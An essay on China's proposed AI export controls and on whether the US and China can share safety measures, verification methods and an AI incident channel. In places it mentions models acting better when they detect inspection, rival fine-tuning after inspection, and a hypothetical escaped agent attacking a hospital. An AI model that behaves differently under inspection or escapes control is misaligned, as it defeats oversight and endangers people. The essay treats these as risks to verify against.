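For safety, part of this is backwards. Publishing a model's weights gets an easier licence than installing the model for one known customer, even though a developer that publishes the weights gives up the influence over the model's use that it would keep with a single customer. The difference makes more sense as industrial policy. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly there to protect intellectual property, and the government also wants Chinese models to spread. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry said the controls were meant both to keep AI under human control and to encourage open-source development.

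The exemption for published technology also gives developers a reason to publish quickly. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a model above the thresholds can avoid the licence by releasing the weights before the rule takes effect. The incentive is stronger for a model with prohibited hacking abilities, because the automatic licence applies only to restricted technology. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot were more cautious and weakened their models' hacking abilities.

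It is not clear how automatic the licences would be. The ministry promised that exports could go ahead almost as soon as a company reported them. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for issuing automatic licences for technology, and that those for goods usually take ten working days. A two-week delay would hardly matter to a developer, but officials could also find reasons to refuse a licence.

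One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state broadcaster's account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open releases by 22 October. The broadcaster wanted to reassure the industry, but if its account is right, registration took less than a week.

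Public comments closed on 15 November, but the controls were not final in early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), published by the Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, said the ministries were still expected to settle the final scope. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described the changes as a proposal.

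If the ministries adopt the draft, more models will fall under it each year without any change to the rule. Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Colville expects the government to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, at least at first, but warns it could later use the licences to delay or block the best ones. The rest of the world would then need Beijing's permission for much of the open technology that is supposed to keep any one state from controlling AI.

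## Can rival states share safety measures or agree on them?

Rival states can share some safety measures, as the United States and the Soviet Union did while aiming nuclear weapons at each other. In AI, a government can safely give a rival accident alerts, reporting rules and some test methods. An agreement on how models must behave would be much harder, because neither side can easily check the other's models. By late November 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed on a channel for AI incidents but had not said publicly what counts as an incident.

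### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock in the firing circuit of a nuclear weapon that stops soldiers without the code from setting it off. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. It wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the United States shared basic designs with Moscow. Both governments saw the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything sensitive about the weapons.

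Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) finds that American efforts to help other countries with nuclear safety and security mostly succeeded with the Soviet Union and post-Soviet Russia and mostly failed with China and Pakistan. Ding attributes much of the difference to how complicated the technology was. A government can share a simple lock by describing the idea, but a complicated one may require experts from both countries to work together for a long time, and the helper has to trust the other side with details that could reveal how its own weapons work.

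By the 1990s, American engineers had built the locks much deeper into their warheads, so explaining the locks had become riskier. The Clinton administration decided not to share them with China. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan other security equipment but not the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

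Trust between scientists is easy to destroy. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the United States and China began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. Their weapons laboratories made contact only in the 1990s. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the laboratories stopped working together. American and Russian weapons scientists, by contrast, spent years securing nuclear material together after the Soviet Union collapsed.

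China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Experts from the two countries discussed nuclear security at the centre in July 2026, but not as official delegations.

Four cases is a small sample, and politics could explain both the trust and the transfers. Russia in the 1990s was poor and on good terms with Washington, so it might have accepted help even if its scientists had never met the scientists offering it. Still, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the locks, that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. If that is right, American and Chinese safety researchers should meet now, while they have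 little to share, because they will not have time to build trust during an emergency.

### Where the comparison fails

Some AI safety methods also make a model more capable, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way to train models to refuse requests. Developers also use it to make models follow instructions, so a rival that learned to do it better would probably get a more useful product as well as a safer one. RAND therefore advises Washington to avoid technical cooperation and focus on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

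The comparison with nuclear locks also fits loss of control better than misuse. A nuclear lock helps a ruler keep sole command of his own weapons, so he has good reason to leave it on. The same reason applies to a safeguard that makes AI agents obey him, but not to one that makes them refuse requests that would harm strangers. A rival that receives both may therefore keep only the first.

Safety measures are in one respect easier to share for AI than for weapons, because researchers publish much of what they know about AI safety, whereas the American government classified its weapons designs. Anyone in Beijing can read how O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on dangerous biology out of a model's training data. Scientists in the two countries also work together. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 Americans have written more AI safety papers with coauthors in China than in any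 other country, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors.

Open cooperation has also spread AI capabilities. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field and benefited developers in both the United States and China.

### What can a government safely give a rival?

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of any joint project. It could make the most advanced AI more capable or help the rival catch up. It could also expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software. They do not weigh the benefits. They conclude that shared protocols and research on verification are easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

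Applied to particular measures, their questions and RAND's advice suggest roughly the following order, from the safest to the most dangerous to share.

| Measure | Example | Main danger | Can a rival have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | A common definition of an AI incident | A government bends the rules to favour its own companies | Yes |
| Incident alerts | A warning that an agent has escaped and is attacking hospitals | The alert reveals a new ability or a weak point | Yes, without the details of how the agent did it |
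| General testing tools | Software that runs tests and records the results | Developers can also use it to improve their models | Mostly |
| Training techniques | Better ways to make a model follow instructions | The rival's models become more capable | Only some |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Questions about weapons, and ways to get the best answers | The test helps someone build what it is meant to detect | Rarely |

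Test methods fall into more than one row because some parts of a test are more sensitive than others. The British government's AI institute already publishes Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and Bucknall and colleagues think such general tools reveal little that is sensitive. Test questions can be more sensitive, because someone who wants a model that can design a pathogen could use a good set of biology questions and answers to measure progress.

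Testers also try to get the best performance they can from a model, because a test that underestimates its abilities also understates the danger. Some years ago, researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when the prompt told them to "think step by step". Some developers now include that instruction in their models' system prompts. A tester who shares such a technique with a rival also improves the rival's model, even if both only meant to measure the danger.

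Governments need to judge case by case which training techniques are safe to share. Filtering weapons material out of the training data does not make a model more capable, so a government loses little by teaching a rival how to do it. But the list of documents to remove would show anyone who wants to make a weapon what to read, so it would be wiser to share the method than the list.

A country that receives help also has to worry. A Chinese laboratory that installed American monitoring software would wonder whether the software sent information to the US government, much as Pakistani officials wondered about the locks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing shared verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws, which would make a hidden backdoor more likely to be discovered.

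### What could each side check?

In the race model, a leader's caution depends on how likely it thinks it is that its rival's safeguards are real. Arms control inspectors have dealt with similar doubts by agreeing in advance on what they may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved cameras of a fixed resolution, and the host could check before the flight that the plane carried nothing else. Bucknall and colleagues propose the same principle for AI, with inspectors only confirming or refuting claims the other side has already made.

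Inspectors can check some promises about AI training by counting chips, without seeing the model. Suppose a developer promises not to use more than 10^26 calculations to train any model over the next six months. Inspectors count 10,000 chips in its data centre, each capable of 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second. At that rate, the developer would need more than nine months to reach the limit, so the inspectors only have to make sure that nobody brings in more chips.

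Inspectors could still miss a data centre they don't know about, or chips that the developer rents abroad. They would also learn something about the security of the sites they visit, which the host would dislike. Some researchers want to build the checks into hardware, but Bucknall and colleagues call these methods "nascent", note that the hardware would have to survive physical tampering, and suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a backup.

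A promise that a model will refuse to help with a biological weapon is much harder to verify than a limit on chips. An inspector can count chips, and their number limits what a developer can do, but the inspector has to infer a model's tendency to refuse from a sample of its answers. If the model refuses all 3,000 randomly chosen requests in a test, the inspector can say with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about one in 1,000. A service that received 10 million such requests could still help with around 10,000 of them.

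Real attackers don't choose their requests at random either, so a model that passes a test on randomly sampled requests may still comply with theirs, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did in FAR.AI's tests. The model may also detect that it is being inspected and behave better than usual.

Even a perfect test would apply only to the copy that inspectors tested. A state could present a model that passes, then fine-tune another copy for a few thousand dollars after the inspectors leave. A digital fingerprint of the weights would show whether someone had changed them, but only on machines that the inspectors could examine. An army is unlikely to let a rival examine the machines it uses to plan operations.

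Mathematical proof is not yet a substitute. Engineers can prove that some software meets a specification, but Bucknall and colleagues judge these methods inadequate for language models and for agents that interact with people. Other researchers are working on ways to prove that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data, which might one day let the developer show that it left out data on dangerous biology.

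The United States can currently check Chinese models more thoroughly than China can check American ones. When a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, American testers can download them and attack the model for as long as they like. Chinese testers can study the best American models only through a service that may ban them. A mutual agreement on model behaviour would therefore require more of American companies, which would have to give a foreign rival's testers access to their most valuable product.

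### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden put the subject on the agenda of their 2023 summit. The Chinese foreign ministry called the exchange "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). Each side explained how it saw the risks, and China complained about American restrictions on its technology, a complaint that has come up at almost every meeting since.

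Biden and Xi produced the first concrete statement in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary included the same point. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had said so.

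As the White House worded it, the statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Bucknall and colleagues describe it as also an agreement not to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. An AI system could still read the radar data and tell a president that missiles were on their way, which would largely determine his decision even though he remained in control of it.

No inspectors verify the promise, and it is hard to imagine what they would inspect. It may hold anyway because neither leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war without his approval. The nuclear locks stayed on for the same reason.

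AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University (2026) wrote that the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". American and Chinese specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the newly announced channels would lead to. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that the official AI talks planned for September would be the first under Trump.

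Xi came to Washington in late September and said both countries had the "capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. They agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, neither of which commits developers in either country to do anything.

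On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at their next meeting, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go further than RAND advised. It seems fairly safe if officials compare who tests a model and when, and riskier if they compare ways to bring out its most harmful behaviour.

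Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The two governments described the results of their meetings differently.

| Meeting | American wording | Chinese wording |
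|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | An official summary made the same point |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for AI-related incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control |

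In September the US and China differed mostly over what to call the technology. Trump said that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The choice of term could matter later, because an agreement on superintelligence might seem to leave out ordinary systems that are already dangerous.

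The difference over Shenzhen is more serious. In Xinhua's account, as given by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That passage is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention the military, which Bessent's version addresses specifically. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) places the two versions side by side and treats them as one agreement.

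Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently. In the interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he spoke of "any" military decision and then of "major military actions". A general could order an offensive and let thousands of drones choose their own targets, which the narrower version would allow and the broader one would forbid. "Involved" is also weak, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike after two seconds.

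At the same summit, Trump spoke against global regulation of AI. A promise between two leaders fits this view better than a treaty, because no international body would enforce it and either leader could interpret it as he liked. Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese side announced more cooperation on AI but the meeting brought no major breakthrough. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they had tariffs to settle.

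### Who would send the alert?

The incident channel is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed on, but it could go unused. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for it or what each side would have to tell the other.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and shuts down a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government, which would have a strong reason to tell them quickly that it was an accident and to help stop the agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives a similar example in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the alert would have to come with evidence, such as records of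 what the agent had done, which the laboratory might consider secret.

Washington also can't share information about AI incidents it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo told VOA that each country would first need a domestic rule requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff. He suggested an agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country as a likely trigger. California's law may not cover a break-in that injures nobody, and it requires companies to report to the state government rather than to Washington. In China, local officials might hide an incident from Beijing.

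Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to accept limits. He still sees some value in talking to understand the risks and build confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about what each side fears and what it can do at home. Ding's nuclear cases support this modest start, since officials who already know each other are more likely to believe an alert.

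### The organisation in Shanghai

China has also built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

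Arab48, an Arabic news site, counts 12 Asian and 10 African countries among the founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos also signed. Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, so not all the signatories are dictatorships. But the United States is not a member, and without it the organisation can do little about the race to build the most advanced AI.

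The organisation seems to focus more on access to AI than on limits on it. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The published descriptions of the agreement mention no inspections and no safety test that members must pass. Members could add these later. A common definition of an AI incident would be a sensible first step, because it is safe to share and smaller countries need warnings too.

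They may find it harder to agree on weapons. Two of the founders, Russia and Belarus, voted in October against the UN negotiations on autonomous weapons.
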